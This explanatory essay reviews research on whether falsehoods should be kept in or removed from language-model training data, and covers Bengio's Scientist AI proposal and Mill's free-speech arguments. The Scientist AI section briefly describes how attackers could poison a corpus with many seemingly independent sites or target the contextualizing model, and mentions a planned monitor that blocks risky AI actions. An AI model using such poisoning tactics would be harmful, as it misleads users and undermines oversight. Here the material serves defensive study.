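A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. When the model processes "France", it retrieves the memorised attribute "Paris". The attribute that follows in the text makes a contribution with the opposite sign. If that attribute is "Paris", the two largely cancel, but if it is "Rome", both remain. A true statement therefore leaves a shorter vector (the list of numbers, seen as an arrow) than a false one. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which strengthens whatever else was in the shorter ones,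 including the prediction for the next subject. As a result, the model makes that prediction more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

The researchers then varied the share of true examples. The truth direction emerged later when the share was higher. It still emerged when 999 examples in 1,000 were true, but not when all of them were.

Their simplified theory predicts a truth direction even in that last case, since the cancelling is a by-product of learning the facts. But the theory assumes fixed attention, where the model always averages over all the tokens so far. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn what to attend to and trained it only on true examples, it soon attended only to the current token, because the first fact never helped it predict the second.

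This experiment gives some support to those who would leave falsehoods in, because having some false examples mattered. But one in 1,000 was enough, or about 6,400 in a full training run of 6.4 million. An editor that fixed 95% of the faulty web pages in Yang's count and added no errors to the others would still leave errors on about 1.3 checkable pages in 1,000. The comparison is rough because web pages are not toy examples, but the experiment seems to be evidence against a perfectly clean corpus, which nobody can produce anyway, and hardly any evidence against cleaning.

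In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a given subject. A direction learned this way would classify popular misconceptions as true, as would an editor trained on the uncorrected web, and leaving more misconceptions in the corpus would make this worse.

Ravfogel and colleagues found similar results with ordinary sentences. They trained small transformers of two to nine layers on pairs of simple factual sentences, such as where someone worked. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. These models also memorised first and separated true from false later. Each model learned only one kind of fact, though, so the experiment does not show that a single direction would work for several kinds.

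The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. When false sentences came first, pushing the model's internal activity along the truth direction made the correct answer more likely again. These results fit the hypothesis, but Llama might have been continuing a visible pattern of wrong answers. Nobody retrained it without false text, so the test cannot show that false text gave it a truth direction.

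### Truthful and untruthful speakers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offered an earlier explanation of the same puzzle, proposing that models group similar sources. The BBC and the *New York Times* share beliefs and a formal style, so a model can represent them as a single truthful "persona" and use it to predict what either would write, even on subjects where it has read only one of them. On this view, a model learns what truthful writers have in common partly by contrasting them with untruthful ones.

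Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant model. A linear classifier could use Alpaca's internal activity while the model read a question to predict, somewhat better than chance, whether its answer would be truthful. After they trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions, its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same test rose from 39% to 74%. Training it on untruthful answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Because the two sets of questions had no facts in common, the researchers concluded that training had moved Alpaca towards a persona it already represented.

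The increase is less impressive than it looks. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false premise, and Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error. Untruthful training had a much clearer effect, lowering the share to 31%.

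They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the training text completely. Four imaginary speakers wrote equations using made-up operators, each with one true meaning and one false one. In one version, two speakers nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each speaker was reliable about a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. It was harder to predict from the model's activity whether its answer would be true in the second version. This suggests that the arrangement of falsehoods matters as well as their number: a model can learn a general distinction when some speakers are reliably right and others reliably wrong. (Recording who said what would make that arrangement easier to learn.)

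Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a truth direction can form even when true and false examples don't differ in style. In their artificial world, both kinds of example used the same format and vocabulary.

### More toxic text, easier correction

The most direct evidence that bad training text can be useful concerns toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To this the researchers added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

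They expected the 4chan posts to help because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. In a tiny test network, patterns that were rare in training overlapped most with others. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, the direction that represents it may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and suppressing it will damage them too. Adding toxic text should make that direction more distinct and easier to suppress.

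The results mostly supported this. Without correction, models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic, but the model trained on 10% 4chan text was easier to correct than the one trained on none. The main correction was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on good examples and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table shows toxicity on prompts from the ToxiGen test, on a 0–100 scale, with the loss on ordinary text in brackets.

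| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

The 2.6 in the strong-steering row came from a model that had also become much worse at predicting text, so it is fairer to compare weak steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and had a much lower loss (2.65 against 2.88). With fine-tuning on examples instead of steering, training on 4chan text gave almost no advantage. Its benefit under steering began to shrink once it made up more than 10% of the data.

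Toxicity is usually easier than falsehood to recognise from the wording. Developers can also collect toxic examples and steer a model away from them without settling any question of fact, whereas steering it away from falsehood requires first knowing which statements are false. Li and colleagues leave to future work whether their result holds for other traits.

A newer experiment seems at first to point the other way. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training text and then taught the models to refuse medical questions while answering others. One might expect a model that had never read about medicine to have trouble recognising a medical question. In fact, models that had lost only the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the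 others. (Models that had lost whole documents did badly, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.)

Rathi and Radford argue that this does not contradict the toxicity results. Their models only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. Recognising toxicity is harder, because toxic remarks use words that the model has seen in harmless contexts. The filtered models did struggle to distinguish between fields *within* medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. Falsehood seems closer to toxicity, since "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains no unfamiliar words. If their explanation is right, the success of filtering out medicine is weak evidence for filtering out errors.

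### Immunization with labelled falsehoods

A developer who wants a model to learn about falsehoods could label them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose a method they call immunization, based on the psychological theory that people resist persuasion better after meeting a weakened version of it. Developers would take false claims that fact-checkers have examined, mark each one as false, and pair it with a correction. They would then mix these pairs into fine-tuning, a part of post-training, as 5–10% of the tokens.

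Under the proposal, the false claims should cover many subjects and styles of argument, so that models learn to resist misleading patterns and don't just memorise a list. Developers should store the claims separately from ordinary training text and document where each one came from. The claims must also be labelled as false, because without labels they would simply add misinformation to the training data.

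Raza and colleagues tested the idea on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They combined 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the claims made up 5% of the examples. On average, the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models rejected 76% of 200 false claims not seen in training, up from 45.8%. The researchers also varied the share of false claims for one model, Mistral 7B. MMLU, in the last column, is an exam covering 57 academic subjects.

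| Share of labelled falsehoods | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Some of the benefit carried over to new subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false scientific claims and 62% of false political ones.

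The rejection test contains no true claims, so a model that called everything false would score 100%. TruthfulQA does not rule out that a model is doing this, because "no" is so often the right answer there. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunization could make models refuse legitimate questions, but they do not report measuring whether it does.

The experiments do not show that the models needed to see the falsehoods. The 0% row gives results for the original model, not one fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone. The researchers also did not try giving a model the same corrections as plain statements of fact, without the false claims. Rejection rose with the dose, so the labelled pairs probably had some effect beyond that of fine-tuning in general, but that effect might have come from the corrections or from practice in saying "false".

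More importantly, all four models had finished pretraining before they were immunized, so a developer could correct the pretraining text and still immunize the model afterwards. Immunization also requires people to decide which claims are false, which they can do for 1,611 well-known claims but not for every claim in trillions of tokens.

Several groups have tried something similar during pretraining, though with harmful content rather than falsehoods. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful web pages with added context instead of deleting them. For example, the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also tagged harmful passages in the training text, then steered the finished model away from continuations likely to produce the tag. Together with filtering and written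 examples of refusals, these changes reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. The combined figure does not show how much the rewritten pages contributed.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares the approaches more directly. It reports that filtering and rewriting did not stop a model from generalising from safe text to unsafe behaviour, but adding reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text did.

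In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the text used at the very end of pretraining. One version of a billion-parameter model finished on unsafe draft answers accompanied by critiques or revisions, and another finished on ordinary web text. After the next stage of training, on good examples, both refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web-text version, but by only 24 in the other. General writing about values and good behaviour, used at the same point in pretraining, gave little or no protection. These results fit the idea that training on a bad answer together with an explanation of what is wrong with it benefits a model, although Lu and colleagues did not test the critiques without the bad answers.

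### Would it hold for the largest models?

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those developers now sell. The one-layer models learned 512 facts, and the Olmo models were trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean text, while a commercial model may be trained on more than 10 trillion. Larger models have more dimensions, so a rare concept may not have to share its direction with others, and the advantage of extra toxic text could disappear. Effects do change with scale. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Lu and colleagues found that the protective effect of the final text fell almost to zero when that text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the model's earlier training data.

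Defenders can reply that models of any size have an incentive to track truth. If false statements do cluster, any model that predicts text can lower its loss by detecting them, and a larger model should detect them better. Llama 3 8B is far bigger than the toy models and reacted to false sentences as the hypothesis predicts. The experiments on correcting data also used models of similar size, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the objection applies to both sides. Still, exact numbers, such as the 10% of toxic text that worked best for Olmo-1B, can't be carried over to larger models.

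Scale also supports the case for removing falsehoods. If one page in 1,000 in a corpus the size of FineWeb were false, the false pages would still total about 15 billion tokens, so cleaning would hardly leave a model short of false examples. But the kind of falsehood that survives may matter more than the amount. An editor will most easily catch pages that are wrong from start to finish, and will miss the misplaced zero in an otherwise sound article. The co-occurrence hypothesis depends on pages that are wrong throughout, so a corrected corpus could contain plenty of errors and still have lost the pattern that teaches a model to tell true from false.

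## The case for recording who said what

Developers could make every statement in a training corpus true, without checking any claims about the world, by replacing each claim with a record of who made it and when. If a travel blog said in March 2014 that the capital of Australia is Sydney, leaving that sentence in the corpus trains the model to repeat it, and deleting it requires the developer to decide that it is false. The developer can instead record that the blog made the claim in March 2014, which is true whether or not the claim is.

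The developer needs to know only what a page says and where it came from, which is much easier to establish than whether it is right. The records preserve what mistaken people believe, which a model needs in order to answer them. No model edits the content, so none can introduce its own misconceptions into it. If doctors change their minds about a drug, the records of what earlier doctors said are still accurate and can stay as they are. The records also show which sources tend to be right and which tend to be wrong. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment with imaginary speakers, this pattern made truth easier to detect.

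But a user who asks for the capital of Australia wants the answer, not a report of what a blog said. The model therefore has to infer from the records which claims are true.

### Scientist AI

The most developed version of this idea comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who in June 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal. LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. Bengio and his colleagues are mainly concerned with safety. They think ordinary language models pick up goals by imitating people, and they want a model that makes predictions without having goals of its own. Much of their argument depends on how the system would treat its training text.

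They call this treatment epistemic contextualization. It turns each source into a set of records, and every record is one of two kinds:

- A *factual observation* gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A *communication act* says that a named agent uttered something, and gives the source, the venue and the time.

Factual observations and communication acts have different syntax, so a model can easily tell them apart. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that calls the process a "truthification pipeline", Bengio explains that anything not clearly a factual observation goes in as a communication act, including claims in scientific papers as well as tweets. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared.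 A contextualized corpus records that the Society said so in 2025. The same method works for text that asserts nothing, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

A model that learned only to predict such records could become very good at predicting who says what without ever estimating whether any of it is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the truth of each claim as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain what people observe. Whenever the system explains why someone asserted *x*, it must consider "*x* is true" as one possible reason and give it a probability. Other reasons might be that the speaker was misinformed or was trying to sell something. One component, the Explainer, proposes reasons in ordinary language, and another, the Predictor, estimates how likely they are.

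The target for the Predictor's estimates is the Bayesian posterior:

P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D*ₙ*).

D*ₙ* is the collection of *n* records, and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any records are seen. The formula gives the posterior, the probability that *y* is true given the context *x* and all the records. Training minimises an error measure that is zero only when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a problem this large, so the Predictor would approximate it.

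The prior favours theories of the world with short descriptions. Suppose hundreds of chemists, textbooks and safety sheets, in several languages, say that a compound dissolves in water. A theory that includes this fact explains all of those statements at once, whereas a theory without it needs a separate explanation for each, so its description is longer. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect theories containing such facts to be more probable.

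A user would query the finished Predictor in factual syntax. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05, the estimated probability of rain. An ordinary language model outputs probabilities only for words, even if it has an internal truth direction.

### A health claim, worked through

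Suppose a wellness blog published this on 12 May 2021: "Hi everyone! Beetroot juice prevents migraine. A clinic in Leeds found fewer attacks in 14 of 20 patients. And it tastes lovely." Contextualization might turn the post into four records, each with the blog's address and the date.

| Text | Record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hi everyone! | The blogger wrote "Hi everyone!" | Nothing |
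| Beetroot juice prevents migraine. | The blogger claimed that beetroot juice prevents migraine. | Whether it does |
| A clinic in Leeds found fewer attacks in 14 of 20 patients. | The blogger claimed that a clinic in Leeds found this. | Whether the clinic found it, and whether the clinic was right |
| And it tastes lovely. | The blogger expressed a liking for the taste. | Nothing that evidence could settle |

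If the corpus also contained the patients' headache diaries, developers could record the counts as factual observations. They would establish what 20 people wrote down, but not that the juice caused the difference.

Bayes' rule determines how much the blog's claim, *h*, should change the model's confidence in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts by giving *h* a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and that bloggers who write about beetroot juice and migraine recommend the juice with probability 0.6 if *h* is true and 0.3 if it is false. One page that makes the claim then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.3 = 2.

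Now four more blogs make the same claim. If each blogger reached this view independently, each page doubles the odds again. But if all four simply copied the first blog, they would have made the claim whether or not it was true, so their pages leave the odds unchanged. For cases in between, let *c* be the probability that a blogger copies instead of making an independent judgement. Each extra page then multiplies the odds by

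(*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*)).

With *c* = 0.8 this is about 1.07.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of *h* |
|---|---|---|
| No pages | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One page | 2 to 9 | 0.18 |
| Five independent pages | 32 to 9 | 0.78 |
| One page and four copies | 2 to 9 | 0.18 |
| One page and four that each copy with probability 0.8 | 2.6 to 9 | 0.23 |

Ordinary pretraining counts every page, whoever copied whom, and paraphrased copies get past the removal of near-duplicates.

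The records also don't show who copied whom. A model would have to infer this from dates, shared wording or shared mistakes. If the clinic is in Bradford and all five blogs put it in Leeds, the blogs probably share a source. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a model need not become more confident that the Earth is flat because many people say so. The better explanation is that those people form a group with a shared false belief. But that explanation is better only because there is so much other evidence about the shape of the Earth, whereas there may be little evidence about beetroot juice besides the blogs.

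Popular misconceptions are even harder to trace to a common source. Most people who say that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck probably heard it as children. They are no more independent of one another than the copying bloggers, but no date or wording shows this.

### What the proposal leaves out

Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for contextualization but not a complete algorithm, and writing one would involve many awkward decisions. A crawler records a page's address, but the page often lacks the author's name or the date the text was written. The algorithm would also have to determine whether a sentence is a claim at all. If a robot in an Asimov story recites the Three Laws, it would be false to record that Asimov claimed robots obey them.

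The computation required is another obstacle. Someone would have to run a model over every page and produce records at least as long as the text they replace, which would take about as much computation as rewriting the whole corpus. Developers also couldn't convert the models they already have, because the design requires a Predictor that has learned only from contextualized data, though Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an ordinary language model on such data as a preliminary test.

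The theory also assumes that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect once the model is in use. Bengio and colleagues think that such an attack would be difficult, but they leave it outside their analysis. Contextualization should help against cruder data poisoning, the deliberate planting of text in a corpus, because a planted page enters only as evidence that some website made a claim. An attacker might respond by setting up many sites that don't seem connected, since five blogs that look independent raise the probability in the beetroot example from 0.10 to 0.78. An attacker could also target the contextualizing model. In the talk, Bengio added that developers must secure the collection process so that each page really comes from the site recorded as its source.

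Their claims about accuracy concern what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. They also depend on the Predictor's learning what factual syntax means in subjects where it has rarely or never seen an observed fact. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption to test, and suggest some ways of doing so:

- Give the Predictor pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask if *x* is true or if someone said *x*.
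- Check that its answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated.
- Check that it does not give high probabilities to statements that contradict each other.

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a model trained on contextualized data, but it has the means to try. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, it announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a system that estimates whether another AI's actions would cause harm and blocks the risky ones. For now, the evidence comes from experiments that test parts of the idea.

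### Putting web addresses beside documents

The simplest way to tell a model where a document came from is to put the address in front of it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this with the domain name, so that a Wikipedia article began with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model was given the address but not trained to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. Without this step, the model averaged 50.3% on their tests, which don't include addresses, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training.

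With the final step included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% over ten tests. An ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion tokens to reach that average, so using the addresses cut the training data needed by a third.

On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence of greater truthfulness, because with 817 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

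They then replaced the domain name with other kinds of metadata:

| Metadata | Example | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7% |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7% |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8% |
| Ending only | org | 56.2% |
| Scrambled domain name | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7% |
| Topic written by a model | Technology leader biography | 56.6% |

The ending alone gave about half the benefit, and the full address was hardly better than the domain name. Naming only the most common sites and marking the rest as "unknown" did worse than naming them all. This suggests that knowing the source helps even for sites with few pages in the corpus.

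The result with scrambled names is the most informative. A code like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" shows only that the documents carrying it belong together, yet it produced the full gain. Topic labels, which don't identify a source at all, worked about as well. So the improvement is not good evidence that the model learned which sites to believe.

Each site kept the same code throughout training, so a model could still have learned that documents under one code were more useful than those under another. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, along with the simpler one that grouping documents helps the model organise what it learns.

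They also put web addresses in front of test questions. On a test of common sense, with no worked examples, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, and 60.9% with that of factmonster.com, a trivia site. The model had evidently learned something about the text that goes with an address, but that might be the format of a quiz rather than the accuracy of its answers. Addresses written to suit each test raised the average over the ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%. One of them, www.factquizmaster.com, was made up, so the model could not have learned how accurate that site was.

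Even if putting a trivia site's address in front of a question did make the model more accurate, the question would still be about what such a site would publish, whereas a query in Bengio's factual syntax would be about the world. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't test whether a model can learn that difference.

### Learning which source to trust

An older experiment tested more directly whether a model learns which sources are reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

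1. They took 4,000 famous people and gave them random codes, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
2. In the first stage, the model learned from questions and answers about some of the codes ("What did xyz do?", "Queen") and from separate definitions, which said whose code each was. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other tag never did.
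3. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new codes, some with each tag. Both tags now came with correct definitions.
4. The researchers then asked questions about the new codes.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings before training, and the second stage included no questions that could have rewarded the model for treating them differently. It must have learned in the first stage to absorb more from definitions with the reliable tag.

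Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant", and show their size in graphs without giving numbers. They repeated the main experiment 20 times with new tags and codes. The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind a code, although it answered fewer of those questions correctly overall.

On the direct question about names, however, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one. The researchers were unsure why, but the model may have learned to give less weight to definitions from the unreliable source without learning to give extra weight to those from the reliable one. In another version that combined the two stages, the model did do better with the reliable tag.

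The strength of the effect in a commercial model is hard to predict. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, which suggests it could be stronger in the models developers sell. But it weakened as the researchers increased the number of examples the model processed between adjustments, and practically disappeared when that number covered almost the whole dataset. Those models also learned less in general. All the data was artificial, and the effect appeared only when the definitions followed a particular word order.

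The model learned to rely on text with the reliable tag because that text agreed with the rest of the training data. A website that repeats popular misconceptions also agrees with a lot of other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could learn to rely on conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings in the same way.

### When a trusted source is wrong

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were not perfectly reliable. A tag that was right only half the time had no effect on the model. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false, the model absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones. It did so even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

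A model that followed Bayes' rule would combine a source's record with how likely the claim was to begin with. Suppose a newspaper is 19 times as likely to print a claim if it is true as if it is false. A claim with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise only to about 2%, while one that started at 50% would rise to 95%. So the model would still give a low probability to a good newspaper's most surprising errors, but a high one to small, plausible errors like most of those that Nikkei corrected.

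Recording who said what has an advantage here because newspapers publish corrections. A correction enters the corpus as a later statement by the same source, and newspapers rarely correct claims that were true. If a model can connect the correction to the original article, nobody has to find and edit that article or the pages that quoted it.

### What anchors the factual category

The Predictor needs some statements it can treat as settled, and factual observations supply them. But most questions people ask are about things nobody has measured or proved. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio acknowledged that on subjects such as psychology, history and society there are usually only communication acts, which often contradict one another.

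In those subjects, the Predictor's data never includes an observation of whether *x* is true. The variable might come to mean something slightly different, such as "most well-informed people would say *x*", which explains the records almost as well. The Predictor would then be presenting expert opinion as truth.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable's meaning depends on everything it has to explain. "*x* is true" must fit with paraphrases and translations of *x*, statements that imply or contradict it, and any relevant measurements. A variable with a distorted meaning would fit only some of this evidence, and it would take a longer description, which the prior penalises. This is convincing for the shape of the Earth, where measurements can differ from opinions, but less so for the motives of a medieval king, because the data may never show a case in which the experts were wrong. Bengio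 named this kind of drift in meaning when asked at the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest. He said that it was impossible to rule out completely and suggested designing tests for it.

Someone also has to decide which statements can go in without a source. The definition admits only measurements, the output of computations and proven statements. But Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as their example of a verified fact, and LawZero's explanation adds "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but scientists inferred them from many measurements. If such inferences qualify, developers still have to judge what is true, though for far fewer statements than if they corrected the whole corpus.

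Mistaking a false claim for a factual observation would be especially harmful, because the Predictor treats factual observations as certain, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can lower a probability of 1. If the corpus attributes the claim to a blog instead, other evidence can outweigh it. Bengio and colleagues recommend checks to flag suspicious observations. A developer could also apply the category more strictly. LawZero gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, 55.9°F, as an example of a factual statement. It would be safer to record that a particular weather service reported that figure, but the entry would then be a communication act. If developers treated every measurement this way, the Predictor would have only proofs and the output of computations as certain facts from which to judge other claims.

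## The case against developers ruling on truth

Correcting a corpus means deciding which of its claims are false. Even Bengio's records of who said what require someone to decide which statements count as observed facts. Some people think developers shouldn't make such decisions at all, however good their judgement. The oldest argument for this view comes from a Victorian defence of free speech.

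### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, argued in 1859 that nobody should silence an opinion, even one that all other people reject. His reasoning, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

1. Nobody is infallible, so an opinion that people suppress as false may be true.
2. Even a false opinion often contains part of the truth, which the prevailing view leaves out.
3. People who never hear a true opinion challenged forget the reasons for it, and eventually what it means. They lose the clearer grasp of truth "produced by its collision with error".
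4. Suppressing an opinion therefore harms everyone who would have heard it, whether it is true or false.

Mill argued that people may act on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but may not assume its truth in order to prevent such attempts. He held that people have grounds for relying on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it. This was his answer to the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, and so should be able to suppress opinions on the same basis.

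In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill exempted mathematics from his argument that people need to hear opposing views. All the argument in mathematics is on one side, he wrote, so a student can learn the proofs without hearing anyone deny them. He did not exempt physics, because he thought people could not be so sure of Newton's theory if nobody were free to question it. Physicists kept questioning it, and in the twentieth century Einstein showed that it fails at very high speeds and in strong gravity.

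### Does deletion silence anyone?

Brown (2026) argues in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that people speak in order to be heard, so a social media company that hides a post from everyone's feed needs to justify this just as it would need to justify removing the post. By the same reasoning, if developers delete a web page from their training data and no model learns from it, its author loses part of a possible audience, even though the page stays online and the author can write another. This complaint is weak, since one page in billions has almost no effect on a model's output, and Brown accepts that speakers have no general right to a large audience.

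Readers have a stronger claim than writers when a developer deletes text from a training corpus. Mill thought that suppressing an opinion robs the people who would have heard it, and Brown discusses a right to receive information as well as to give it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa to speak at a university event. The Court accepted that the refusal affected the rights of those who wanted to hear him, but let it stand. If people learn about a subject mainly from chatbots, deleting one side of a dispute from the corpus could affect them in much the same way.

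Mill also thought people should hear opponents' arguments from someone who believes them, not just from their own teachers, with refutations attached. This seems to apply well to language models. A user who wants the best case for an unpopular view needs a model trained on what the view's defenders wrote. If the training data contains only rebuttals, the user will probably get a weak version of that case.

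Leaving the corpus alone doesn't fully meet Mill's objection either. *On Liberty* describes how the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, but kept the books from ordinary believers. A developer that trains a model on everything but then uses post-training to restrict it to approved answers puts its users in the position of those believers.

One reply is that selecting text is different from suppressing it. Encyclopedia editors reject claims every day without assuming that they are infallible, because anyone who disagrees can publish elsewhere and readers can compare the results. Mill's argument therefore applies to an editor only when that editor's decision settles the question for everyone else. Whether a developer's decision does so depends on how many developers there are and how heavily people rely on them.

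### One answer for a billion people

In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. A search engine gives users a list of competing pages to compare. *Position* (2026) points out that a chatbot finds the evidence, judges it and sums it up in one step that the user doesn't see. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that when a few models distribute most knowledge, a few institutions, often private companies, again decide what knowledge spreads.

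Opponents argue that a developer that settles a question in its training data settles it for all its users at once, and that most of them will never notice. They think no company should have that power, even one that is usually right.

Being usually right may not be enough if everyone relies on the same source. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 newspapers each get one question in 20 wrong, independently of one another. On a typical question, about five of them are wrong, and the other 95 can point out the mistake. If everyone instead relies on a single model with the same error rate, the average person receives no more wrong answers than before. But whenever the model is wrong, everyone gets the same wrong answer, and hardly anyone is in a position to notice.

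Few people yet depend on chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, and only 1% call them their main source. However, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so they are relying on the chatbot for the judgement they would need to check its other answers.

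A developer can't give up its power by declining to rule on truth. Its model still gives roughly the same answer to a billion people, and that answer then depends on what is most common on the web. Abiri and Towfigh (2026) object to this in *Epistemic Subordination*. They argue that because online text is mostly English and Western, a model trained on it treats the majority's way of thinking as the default and every other as a deviation. They want the law to cover how training data is chosen, which is nearly the opposite of asking developers to leave the data alone. The argument from power therefore seems to be a stronger objection to having so few models than to correcting any one of them.

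Correcting training data adds a danger of its own. If a system can find and rewrite every statement of a claim, as Musk wants Grok to do, its owner can use it on any claim, and so can a government with influence over the owner. Developers can also change a model's answers for political reasons through post-training, but that leaves the original text in the corpus for the next model to learn from.

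### When the verdict changes

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) said on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne and labelled the statement a fact. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise that the virus could spread in tiny particles that linger in the air. The WHO changed its guidance in stages, and in December 2021 it began describing the virus as airborne on its public information page.

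A developer who cleaned a corpus in April 2020 using the WHO as the authority would have deleted or reversed the pages that turned out to be right. The same could happen in any field. Some of what experts now agree on is false, and whoever discovers the error will at first contradict the consensus, so a rule that removes whatever contradicts the consensus will also remove early corrections.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) suggest that a carmaker could easily meet a strict standard of truthfulness when its AI quotes fuel consumption, but that a health agency might have struggled to meet such a standard if its AI had said in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne.

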